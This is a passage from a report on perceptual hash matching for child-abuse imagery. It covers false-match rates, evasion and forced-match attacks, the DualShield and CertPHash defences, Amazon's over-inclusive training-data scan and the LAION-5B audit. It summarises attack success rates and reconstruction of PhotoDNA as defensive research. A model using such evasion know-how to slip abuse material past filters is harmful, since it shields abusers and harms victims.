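Human review is PhotoDNA's main safeguard against false matches, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also lists it as a remedy. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel think the stricter threshold may be manageable with extensive checking and an appeal process. At five seconds an item, roughly the pace of the Concentrix audit, one person could check 51,000 false matches in 71 hours, while 1.6 million would take nearly 2,300 hours. In each of those checks, a stranger would open an innocent person's photograph. Appeals can also take a long time, and the user may be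 locked out of the account and everything in it until they are resolved.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a Meta transparency report in support of their estimates. The report gave a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, which may be close to their own 0.16% only by coincidence. The 0.12% is presumably the share of flagged items that Meta later restored, whereas the 0.16% is a share of all images screened. If so, Meta's figure measures precision, which depends on how much CSAM people upload, and omits mistakes that nobody appealed.

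### Earlier studies with fewer false matches

Older studies reported better results for these functions. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) tested six functions, including PDQ and NeuralHash, but left out PhotoDNA because Microsoft controls access to it. For each function, they compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The hashes of unrelated images should differ in about half their bits, and PDQ's differed in 128 of 256 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. McKeown and Buchanan concluded that four of the six functions would produce few false matches by chance, and that PDQ was particularly strong. The other two did badly, and one of them produced three separate groups of more than 20,000 photographs with the same hash.

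False matches, however, come from exceptional pairs, which averages don't describe. The closest pair under PDQ differed in only 10 bits. If distances followed a bell curve with the average and spread that McKeown and Buchanan measured, that pair would be 14 standard deviations from the mean and should never turn up in 50 million comparisons. It may have been a real near-duplicate, since they had removed only exact copies from the collection. If it was not, PDQ produces accidental matches that can't be predicted from its average distance.

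Steinebach tested PhotoDNA itself on two sets of photographs. He compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses with one another. He also drew 600 photographs at random from a general collection of 160,000 and compared them with the rest. He found no false matches at either of the thresholds that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later used. The closest pair in the larger set was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. The next closest pair, well outside both thresholds, seemed to come from a single series.

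| Test | Pictures | Function | Comparisons | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKeown and Buchanan | Flickr photographs | NeuralHash | 50 million | 0 (identical fingerprints) |
| Steinebach | Cheerleaders | PhotoDNA | 2 million | 0 |
| Steinebach | General photographs | PhotoDNA | 96 million | 0 |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | No people | PhotoDNA | 20.5 billion | 0 |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | Celebrity faces | PhotoDNA | 19.6 billion | 1 or 32, depending on threshold |

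The studies' findings on false matches are largely consistent. If Steinebach's pictures had produced false matches as often as celebrity faces do, his 98 million comparisons would have yielded an average of 0.16 false matches at the looser threshold and 0.005 at the stricter one. For NeuralHash, 50 million comparisons at the rate for faces would yield 0.03. Finding no false matches was therefore likely whether the function was excellent or merely good.

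Steinebach called his own experiments minimal compared with practical use and warned that a system checking billions of images a day against a larger list might need a stricter threshold. He also noticed that PhotoDNA's fingerprints are unevenly distributed. Each consists of 144 numbers between 0 and 255, which would average 127.5 if all values were equally common, but the average over 160,000 images was about 64. He suggested investigating whether this leads to more false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later measured the same sort of unevenness in NeuralHash.

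### What counts as a missed copy

The disagreement over missed copies is larger. In Steinebach's tests, PhotoDNA matched around 99% of copies after many common kinds of processing, but considerably fewer after some others. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that it matched only 76% and 82% of near-duplicates at the same thresholds.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study treated as a copy. Steinebach made his own copies by running known originals through image software. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for near-duplicates that were already in the collection. Their examples include identical images, images that differ only by a filter, and pairs that show someone in nearly the same pose. Two photographs taken a moment apart are not copies, so a hash function that distinguishes them is arguably working correctly, but this test counts the pair as a miss. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel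 give one total for all these pairs, so readers cannot split the 24.1% into real copies and close poses.

Steinebach, by contrast, regarded photographs from the same series as different pictures. When PhotoDNA gave them similar fingerprints, he described this as an extra ability to recognise similar content. Such a pair would be a false match by his standard but a correct match by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's. This difference cannot explain why they found more false matches, because their broader definition of a copy should have given them fewer. Their far larger number of comparisons and their use of faces are better explanations.

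In medical scans, many copies can lie just beyond a strict threshold. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports a manual check of 5,000 pairs of scans. Of the pairs within the threshold, 99% were duplicates. About a quarter of the sampled pairs beyond it were also duplicates, mostly at distances not far above the threshold. The check covered only the closest candidate that the search had found for each scan, so the quarter is not the share of all duplicates that the function missed. Some of the missed pairs were also not strictly duplicates, although they carried similar risks for anyone training a model on the data.

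How much missed copies matter depends on what the operator is trying to find. In arguing for PhotoDNA, Farid told Fairbrother that people who trade in abuse images have hundreds or thousands of them, so one match is enough to start an investigation. If PhotoDNA misses 24.1% of copies and someone uploads three listed images, the chance that it misses all three is about 1.4%, provided the misses are independent.

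An AI developer cleaning a training set gets no such help, because finding one copy does not remove the others, and every missed copy stays in the data. In the earlier example, where 28% of the prohibited files were new, a drop from 95% to 76% in the share of listed copies caught would reduce the share of all prohibited files found from 68% to 55%.

### Newer figures for PDQ

The most recent large comparison looked at a different use of fingerprints, which is finding the record of where a picture came from after somebody has stripped that record from the file. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested 21 kinds of image fingerprint on a register of 98,985 product photographs. It included PDQ but excluded PhotoDNA and NeuralHash for licensing reasons, so the celebrity test remains the newest evidence on those two.

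Their method avoids the confusion over units. They ran each function on altered copies of 2,000 registered photographs and on unregistered pictures. They set each function's threshold so that the unregistered pictures produced one false match in 10 million comparisons. At that setting, PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies, and the best function, a neural network trained to detect copies, found 75.5%. These percentages are low partly because many of the alterations were drastic, so they are weak evidence of how well the functions find ordinary copies.

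A false-match rate of one in 10 million is also far too high for screening against a long list. In the example of a billion images and a million entries, it would produce 100 million false matches. The lowest rate the benchmark could measure was one in 100 million, which is 500 times the old PhotoDNA figure if that figure is read as a rate per comparison. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a register of ten million items would need a rate of one in a billion or lower to keep each image's chance of a false match below 1%. Their data cannot show whether any of the functions achieves that rate.

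They did measure how much the results depend on the definition of a duplicate. Product catalogues reuse designs, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. In their main analysis, they identified such near-copies in advance so that matching them would not count as a false match. PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies at a threshold that let 1% of unregistered pictures match something. When they treated the near-copies as different products, they had to tighten the threshold to stay at 1%, and PDQ found only 21.4%.

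## Deliberate evasion and forced matches

People can try to defeat a hash matcher in two ways. Evasion means altering a listed image so that its fingerprint moves outside the threshold while the picture still looks much the same. A forced match means altering a harmless picture until its fingerprint falls within the threshold of a listed item. Researchers can estimate accidental error rates from a sample of ordinary photographs, but those rates don't show how well a function withstands deliberate attack. Steinebach left attacks out of his tests of PhotoDNA because he wanted to measure its performance in normal use.

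Evasion mainly harms the people in the pictures, whose abuse keeps circulating, while a forced match mainly harms whoever has the forged file. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe how an attacker could incriminate somebody by sending an innocent image with the same fingerprint as illegal material. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *CertPHash* that a flood of forged images could overload the system with false alarms. They also point out that if a service keeps an allowlist, a list of approved images, forcing a match with one of those images would let an illegal one through.

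An attacker can also frame someone by posting real abuse material from their account, which even a perfect hash function would flag. In Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (2026), Wilde reports that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Intruders had hijacked their social media accounts and posted the material.

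### What attackers have achieved in tests

In 2021, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye reported that an attacker could alter more than 99.9% of their test images so that the hash functions they examined no longer matched them. Researchers produced forced matches for NeuralHash shortly after its release, and later for PhotoDNA and PDQ. These laboratory results don't measure how often people try such attacks on real services.

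Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash notably robust when attackers face realistic limits on how much they can distort an image and how many tries they get. On 100 photographs, no attempt to force a match succeeded against any of the three functions. The evasion results are less uniform than that conclusion suggests. The most successful attack got 1% of images past PDQ and 28% past NeuralHash, but 92% past PhotoDNA.

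The two sides disagree mostly because they assume different attackers. A white-box attacker knows exactly how the function computes a fingerprint, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and look at what comes back. Madden and colleagues tested only black-box attacks, arguing that companies keep their functions secret. They allowed a few thousand tries per image, whereas the earlier black-box studies they criticise had used between tens of thousands and several million. One of those studies also altered images about two to four times as much as Madden and colleagues would accept. Such a strict limit makes sense if the picture has to look untouched, but someone who trades in abuse images may not care about visible damage as long as the picture remains recognisable.

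The definition of success matters just as much. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion only if it changed at least 30% of the fingerprint's bits, because most pairs of different images differ by more than that. They counted a forced match only if the two fingerprints differed in fewer than 10% of their bits. Each rule is defensible, but the finding of robustness holds each attack to the stricter standard, while a real service has only one threshold. If that threshold is 10%, an evader needs to change only a little over 10% of the bits. If it is 30%, a forger only needs to get within 30%, and forgeries succeeded in 83% to 100% of cases in an earlier study that used this looser standard.

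Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, writes in *Separating fact from fiction* that tools like PhotoDNA can recognise images "even if they have been modified to evade detection". This is true of many simple edits, but it is not safe to assume when an attacker understands the hash function or can test it as much as they like.

### Why a hash on a phone is more exposed

When a hash function runs on a user's device, the owner can copy the code, take it apart and test altered pictures against it as often as they like without anyone noticing. Someone attacking a developer's server has to upload each picture and may learn only whether it got through. A failed attempt with a real abuse image could lead to a closed account and a police report. The developer can also limit uploads, watch for repeated attempts and change the function without announcing it.

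The blog Educated Guesswork, discussing Apple's plan for NeuralHash, advised readers to assume that attackers would eventually learn the algorithm. It also pointed out that Apple's claims about verifiability required that outsiders could reverse-engineer the software. In any case, Apple's design did not seriously try to stop evasion, since a user could avoid the scan by turning off photo sharing to iCloud.

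The hash list is also harder to protect on a device. Kulshrestha and Mayer's *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (2021) includes designs that run on the user's device, for settings where disclosing the list is acceptable, and other protocols that can keep the list hidden. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) argues that on-device scanning can fail, be evaded and be abused in many ways. In March 2026, CyberInsider reported on the work of researchers who consider false matches and information leaks especially problematic in on-device scanning, because the system would search billions of private images.

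Keeping a hash function on a server hides it less well than it used to. PDQ has been open-source since 2019. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. An operator can still keep its threshold and its list secret, but attackers may now know how the function itself works.

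### Why loosening the threshold is a poor defence

Loosening the match threshold can catch images altered just enough to push their fingerprints past it, but it also causes many more unrelated images to match each listed item, as PhotoDNA's results on celebrity faces showed.

A looser matching threshold produces more false matches, which affect everyone whose pictures the service screens. An evader can still get past it by altering the image a little more. The looser threshold also makes forging a match easier, because the forged fingerprint can be further from the target.

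Madden and colleagues propose a different defence, which is to flip a random share of the bits in each fingerprint so that an attacker learns less from each try. Flipping a tenth of the bits cut the best evasion rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. If the service uses the scrambled fingerprints for matching, however, the operator would need a threshold loose enough to allow for the flipped bits. With 256-bit fingerprints, even an exact copy would differ from its listed original by about 26 bits on average.

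### DualShield

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DualShield, a defence released in August 2026 that works with an existing hash function without changing it.

One part replaces the single comparison with a vote. The program adds faint random noise, which the attacker cannot predict, to both the uploaded image and the reference image, then computes their fingerprints and checks whether they match. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and accepts the majority result. A small, carefully chosen alteration may push a fingerprint just past the threshold in a single comparison, but it is much less likely to do so in most of the noisy comparisons.

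The other part strengthens a reference image before its owner publishes it. An optimisation program makes small changes to the picture so that slightly altered copies match it by a wide margin and unrelated pictures still do not. The owner publishes only this version, and the platform registers it as the reference. An attacker who downloads the picture starts from a version that is harder to push past the threshold.

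Sun and colleagues tested DualShield on eight learned hashes, which neural networks compute. These included NeuralHash and two networks from the CertPHash project, C-PDNA and C-PDQ. Each test used 300 pairs of images and three strengths of attack. The attacker with full knowledge knew the hash function, the threshold and the defence.

| Average attack success | No defence | Voting only | Voting and strengthened references |
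|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, all eight hashes | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Full knowledge, without the CertPHash networks | 100% | 58.4% | 15.8% |
| No inside knowledge, all eight hashes | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |
| No inside knowledge, without the CertPHash networks | 27.5% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

The rows without the two CertPHash networks, C-PDQ and C-PDNA, are averages of the published results for the other six hashes. They give a fairer picture because C-PDQ matched every pair of unrelated images in the test. C-PDQ's 0% evasion rate under DualShield is meaningless because a hash that matches everything can't be evaded. C-PDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs, which would also make it useless against a long list of known items. Sun and colleagues used the same threshold for all eight hashes, and it may not suit these two.

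The improvement is still large, but it varies with the hash and with how much damage to the image the attacker will accept. Attackers with full knowledge of the system succeeded against 1% of images for the best of the six remaining hashes and 44% for the worst. Across all eight hashes, their success rate averaged 0.09% for the weakest attacks and 30.8% for the strongest, which visibly degraded the picture. Sun and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work, so these figures are not an upper limit.

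DualShield also made *DINOHash* (2025) harder to evade. Singhi, Gupta and Struppek had presented this hash as resistant to attack because they trained it on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool it. Without DualShield, attackers with full knowledge evaded it every time in Sun and colleagues' tests, and those without inside knowledge succeeded 15.6% of the time. DualShield reduced these rates to 14% and zero.

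### What the certified radius guarantees

Test results cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. The vote also allows a mathematical guarantee against every possible change up to a certain size. To measure a change, take the difference in each colour value of each pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The certified radius *R* is the size below which no change to the uploaded image can turn a majority for "match" into a majority for "no match":

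*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and *p* is a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The formula is derived from the worst case, in which a change of size *r* lowers the share of matching comparisons from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*). That share stays above one half as long as *r* is smaller than the radius, *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). At the noise strength Sun and colleagues used (*σ* = 0.1), a 90% majority gives a radius of 0.128. A change of size 0.1 could then reduce the majority to 61% at worst, which still counts as a match. A 60% majority gives a radius of only 0.025.

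Sun and colleagues report an average radius of about 0.3 for all eight hashes. For seven of them it is 0.2993, the highest value the procedure can produce. The procedure uses 100 noisy comparisons to decide the vote and 5,000 more to estimate *p*. Even if all 5,000 match, the lower bound on *p* is only 0.9986 at 99.9% confidence, and 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.9986) is about 0.299. Raising the radius to 0.4 with the same noise would take about 218,000 comparisons, all of them matching. Stronger noise would also raise the maximum radius, but it would make the fingerprints less reliable and the votes less decisive.

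A radius of 0.3 is very small. The images measured 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.3 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.3 / √786,432, or about 0.00034. Image files normally store each value as one of 256 levels, so one step is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the evenly spread change is less than a tenth of a step per value. If the attacker instead changed values by one full step each, the guarantee would cover changes to about 5,850 of them, which is less than 1%. Brightening the whole picture by one step, which nobody would notice, is a change of about 3.5, far outside the guarantee.

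Even the weakest attacks in the experiments changed images by more than 100 times the certified radius, so the low success rates in the table are test results that the guarantee cannot explain. The guarantee also doesn't cover crops, rotations or other edits that rearrange the picture, unless the total change is within the certified radius, which is unlikely.

A certificate also shows only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct. C-PDQ received the same radius as most of the other hashes even though it matched every unrelated pair. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that promises of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks by raising expectations, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging such schemes.

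### Images already in circulation

Strengthening works only on images that nobody has published yet. A company can use it to recognise its own pictures later, including those from its image generator. Sun and colleagues included generated images in their tests. Strengthening cannot help with abuse images already circulating, because an attacker can start from an unstrengthened copy.

For known CSAM, the relevant column of the table is therefore "Voting only". Without the two CertPHash networks, voting lowered the success of attackers with full knowledge from 100% to 58.4%. It lowered the success of attackers without inside knowledge only slightly, from 27.5% to 24.0%.

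Voting also requires the reference image, because DualShield adds noise to it before computing each fingerprint. A company that screens for CSAM has only the hashes and may not legally hold the pictures. The keeper of the list could compute noisy fingerprints in advance, but a million images would need at least 100 million fingerprints, and reusing them would violate DualShield's assumption of fresh noise. Repeated fingerprinting also takes time. At the two milliseconds per image that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set as their limit in 2008, fingerprinting one upload 100 times would take a fifth of a second, and the 5,100 times needed for a certificate would take about ten seconds.

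The full version of DualShield visibly changed the texture of some pictures. On a common similarity scale where 1 means identical, strengthened images scored between 0.63 and 0.99 on average, depending on the hash. The full version also made several hashes worse at recognising copies after ordinary edits. Averaged over the eight hashes, the share of mildly edited copies missed rose from about 0.25% to 6%, and for one hash from 0.5% to 23.6%.

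Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Let *a* be the share of copies that someone has deliberately altered with full knowledge of the system, and suppose that all the others have had a mild ordinary edit. Averaged across the eight hashes, DualShield lowers the miss rate by 86.8 percentage points on the attacked copies and raises it by about 5.7 on the rest. It therefore reduces total misses only if 86.8*a* is greater than 5.7(1 − *a*), or when *a* is above roughly 6%. Against attackers without inside knowledge, the threshold is about 23%. A service whose users rarely try to evade matching could miss more copies with the defence than without it.

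The evidence on false matches is limited. Sun and colleagues checked 2,000 unrelated pairs for each hash. A hash with no false matches in that test could still have a rate as high as about one in 670, and a service with a million-entry list needs a rate many thousands of times lower. One hash's false-match rate rose from 0.05% to 0.3% under DualShield. At 0.3%, each innocent image would match about 3,000 entries on a million-entry list.

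### CertPHash and the cost of retraining

CertPHash builds the protection into the hash function by training a new neural network to imitate the fingerprints of an existing function such as PhotoDNA or PDQ. The training adds one penalty if any permitted change to an image could move the image's fingerprint too far, and another if permitted changes could bring the fingerprints of two different images too close together. It thus addresses both evasion and forced matches, whereas DualShield is designed only against evasion.

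The method calculates limits on how far any permitted change could move the fingerprint. It follows a range of values through the network rather than trying every change. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an input lies between −1 and 2. The first layer multiplies it by 2, giving a range of −2 to 4, and then replaces negative values with zero, leaving 0 to 4. The next two layers multiply by 3 and then by 4, so the output must lie between 0 and 48. For a real image, if every fingerprint in the final range is within the threshold of the original fingerprint, no permitted change can evade the match.

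On everyday photographs, Yang and colleagues could certify 100% of test images against an attacker who changed every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps. They could certify 0.01% for a network trained on examples of attacks but without the worst-case calculation. The 8-step margin is much larger per value than DualShield's, though the two guarantees measure change differently. The photographs were also only 64 by 64 pixels, a sixty-fourth of the area of DualShield's test images.

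The guarantee against forced matches is more limited. Yang and colleagues certified about 95% of images at PDQ's threshold, but only for small pictures of handwritten digits, because the calculation was too demanding for larger networks. They tested the rest with ordinary attacks. When they let attackers exceed the certified limits on everyday photographs, evasion succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 89% for a normally trained network, and forced matches succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 90%. They also tried to make celebrity portraits match sexually explicit images. No attempt succeeded at the attack strength the network had trained for, but 21% did at four times that strength.

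The network also handled ordinary edits well. Yang and colleagues scored each function on how well it separated edited copies from unrelated pictures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 16 kinds of edit, CertPHash averaged 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93, PDQ 0.92 and NeuralHash 0.84. These results are hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that one CertPHash network matched everything. The difference in thresholds or in training pictures may explain some of the discrepancy, but an operator would want to know the cause before adopting either network.

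Training on the everyday photographs took only about six hours on a single graphics processor, compared with a little over one hour for an ordinary network, and the finished function is no slower to use. The larger obstacle is that a retrained network is a new hash function, so list keepers would have to rebuild their lists and every company using them would have to switch to the new function.

DualShield was tested only on learned hashes, whereas PhotoDNA and PDQ are hand-designed. Jiang, Sun and colleagues have developed a defence for one family of hand-designed hashes, aimed at copyright monitoring. They report in their slides on *RD-PHash* that it withstood attacks better than both the unprotected functions and CertPHash, whether or not the attacker had full knowledge of the system. It does not yet have a formal guarantee.

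### Checks that catch forged pictures

A service can also defend against forced matches with safeguards outside the hash function. Apple's plan had three, according to Educated Guesswork. Apple encrypted the hash list so that forgers would not know which hashes to match. A second, independent perceptual hash would check each flagged image on Apple's servers, and a person would then review any images that still matched.

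The second hash can be very effective as long as the forger doesn't know it. Suppose a forged picture matches a listed item perfectly under the first hash, and the second hash has the false-match rate that PhotoDNA showed for celebrity faces at its stricter threshold, about one in 20 billion comparisons. If the service requires both hashes to match the same listed item, the forgery has about a one in 20 billion chance of matching under both. If the second hash may match any item on a million-entry list, the chance is about one in 20,000. Both figures assume that the two hashes make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true for pictures with very similar layouts.

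Requiring two matches makes evasion easier, however, because an altered abuse image needs to get past only one of the hashes. If each hash independently catches 80% of altered copies, requiring both to match catches 64%, while accepting a match from either catches 96%. But accepting either also lets a forger succeed by forcing a match on just one. Sexton compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another, but adding a second hash makes either evasion or forgery easier, depending on whether the operator requires both matches or accepts one.

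## Filtering training data with hash lists

In 2025, Amazon scanned public web data before using it to train AI models, and the scan produced about 250 false matches for every correct one. Nothing suggests that anyone was trying to fool the scan. Amazon (2026) gave the figures in a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The scan flagged 1,098,047 files as possible CSAM, which Amazon removed before training and reported to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of the files as CSAM and judged the other 99.60% to be false positives, and Amazon retracted those 1,093,671 reports.

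The scan may have worked well for cleaning the data. It kept 4,376 abuse images out of the training set, along with about a million harmless files, out of what Amazon describes as "billions of pieces" of public content. Losing so small a share would hardly affect a model. Reporting every match to NCMEC caused the trouble, because a threshold suitable for removing files can be far too loose for reporting them.

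### An over-inclusive threshold

In January 2026, before Amazon published a count of the errors, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, which led to a high percentage of false positives. Bloomberg's investigation also appeared in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. The tool compared each file with a database of known abuse material. Cryptographic hash matching has no threshold to adjust, so Amazon presumably used perceptual hashes.

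Amazon has not disclosed which hash function it used, what threshold it set, whose hash list it searched or exactly how many files it scanned. The spokesperson said the technology was not from Thorn, a non-profit that supplies detection tools to companies. Amazon Photos, the company's photo storage service, does use Thorn's software, and people there verify the matches. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025.

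Without the number of files scanned, nobody outside Amazon can calculate the false-match rate per image. The table shows the rate for two hypothetical totals.

| Files scanned (hypothetical) | Harmless files flagged | Files confirmed as CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.11%, or 1 in 914 | 1 in 229,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.011%, or 1 in 9,140 | 1 in 2.3 million |

Neither rate would be unusual for a perceptual hash, since both fall between the 0.005% and 0.16% that the celebrity test implies for PhotoDNA with a million-entry list. Amazon's flags were still almost all wrong because so little of the material was CSAM. For half of its flags to be right, Amazon could have wrongly flagged only about one harmless file in 229,000 if it scanned a billion files, or one in 2.3 million if it scanned ten billion.

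The loose threshold may not fully explain the false positives. A single mistaken or nearly blank list entry could have matched thousands of files, and Amazon has not said how many different entries the false positives matched. It also hasn't said what its reviewers counted as a false positive, which matters if the list included neutral pictures from abusive series. Amazon has not estimated how many copies of listed images the scan missed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the loose threshold helped.

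### Reports that NCMEC could not use

Amazon opened a separate reporting channel for training data in 2024. In a statement added to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had told NCMEC at the time that these reports would not contain enough information to act on, because the data came from third parties. It kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its others. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn calculated that NCMEC received about 84 of these reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025.

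None of the 1.1 million reports gave the police anything to act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the content or its associated user. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her staff could not trace a file or work to have it removed without knowing where it came from. US law requires companies to report CSAM they become aware of, but it doesn't specify what a report must contain.

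NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports also lacked both the file and its hash, so its analysts had nothing to compare with the listed item and could not notice the errors. NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Throughout 2025, the filter's flags looked to outsiders like an enormous discovery of abuse material, although nearly all of them were wrong.

In January, Amazon's spokesperson said the company did not have the data for an actionable report, but by late April it had reviewed the files and given NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed CSAM where it had them. It had added more filters to its scan, which it says have substantially reduced false positives, though it gives no new rate.

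By August, people at Amazon were checking matches from the public web before reporting them, and the reports included the file and its source address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Checking all 1,098,047 files at five seconds each would take about 1,500 hours, which is manageable for a company of Amazon's size.

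Other AI developers scan their training data too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had turned up potential CSAM, which they reported. Meta and Anthropic said that they also scan, but Anthropic said it has not reported any such material from its training data. A data scientist at Thorn described a big increase over the previous year in companies asking for help cleaning datasets.

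How much these companies found is less clear. McNulty described the reports from Amazon's peers as "a handful", but NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counted more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data besides Amazon's. Neither figure comes with the number of files scanned or a confirmation rate. Amazon's high total therefore doesn't show that its data contained more CSAM than anyone else's, especially now that reviewers have rejected nearly all of that total.

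### Mistaken for AI-generated images

NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the form's documentation, a tick means the file is believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked the box for other reasons, such as when a user tried to upload known CSAM in a prompt. Amazon ticked it for matches in its training data.

In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports (78%) and said none involved AI-generated material. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that such material was proliferating. The newspaper published a correction the next day, but as Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out,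 it still described the reports as AI-generated material and attempts to create it.

Bloomberg's investigation corrected that mistake but initially led to another. Amazon had said that its tool matched files against a database of known abuse material, so Pfefferkorn wrote that all 380,000 reports concerned known CSAM. The next day she added that many of them seemed not to involve CSAM. The review later confirmed only 0.4% of the year's reports. People who took "hash match" to mean "known CSAM" could not have known how loose the threshold was.

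According to NCMEC's full-year figures, Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the more than 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025. Of the total, just over 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM, although another 133,000 lacked enough information to tell how AI was involved. NCMEC now describes Amazon's reports as relating to *potential* CSAM in training datasets. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking NCMEC to define a report with a "generative AI nexus".

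### The Stanford study of LAION-5B

Amazon's training data is private, so outsiders have only the company's account of it. The best-documented search of a public dataset took place in 2023 and examined LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION had compiled from a large crawl of the web. The dataset contained about 5.8 billion links to images, with captions and other information. It didn't include the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it had to download them. Parts of the dataset were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

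For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel searched the dataset using PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes, nearest-neighbour search and classifiers. He was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which researched online harms. He explained how the methods worked together in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

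Thiel could not send every link to PhotoDNA, because he believed the online service accepted five requests a second by default, and at that rate 5.8 billion links would take about 37 years. He started with the entries most likely to be CSAM, judging by their keywords and by a LAION classifier's estimate of how likely each picture was to be unsafe for work. The PhotoDNA service fetched each picture from its link, so his team did not download or view it. He passed the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that could view the pictures and confirm or reject each match.

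Thiel then used confirmed matches to look for more. LAION-5B was built with an embedding for each picture, a list of numbers that places pictures with similar subjects close together. He searched for the nearest neighbours of confirmed images and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, 27 initial matches led to 2,773 neighbours, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those 1,954, or 4.5%, and the 88 were copies of 43 different images. This raised the number of matches in that part from 27 to 115.

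Cryptographic hashes could be used to check images whose links were dead, which PhotoDNA could not do. The dataset's metadata included a cryptographic hash of each image, and NCMEC gave Thiel access to a list of hashes to compare them with, so nobody had to download the images. But this check found only exact copies, and Thiel described it as "not the most desirable way to do it". To look for new material, he ran a classifier made by Thorn on images that PhotoDNA did not flag and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P.

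The study found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). The other 2,218 were unconfirmed, though some may have been correctly flagged.

Thiel wrote in his report that his count was a significant undercount. About 30% of the links he checked were dead. If those had been as likely to lead to CSAM as the others, the confirmed total would have been about 1,440, but he expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than ordinary pictures, which would make the total higher. The search also depended heavily on LAION's unsafe score, so it would tend to miss images that the classifier had wrongly scored as safe. The hash lists were incomplete too. He told Hendrix that the problem was probably at least 30% bigger than what he had found, and that his gut feeling was two to five times.

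LAION had tried to filter the dataset before releasing it, using a machine-learning model and keywords for unwanted content. Matching against a hash list would certainly have removed many of the images Thiel later found. He thought that with help from a child safety organisation, LAION could have removed "100% of all known samples" while compiling the data, which is too optimistic because perceptual hashes miss some copies. Thiel attributed such failures to AI projects being "effectively rushed to market", Fortune (2023) reported.

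### Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. To clean it, LAION (2024) used cryptographic hashes of the images that it had stored since early 2023. It checked these and hashes of the links against lists from C3P, the IWF and Thiel, so its staff did not need to open any suspect links.

| Source of list | Hashes | Matching links |
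|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
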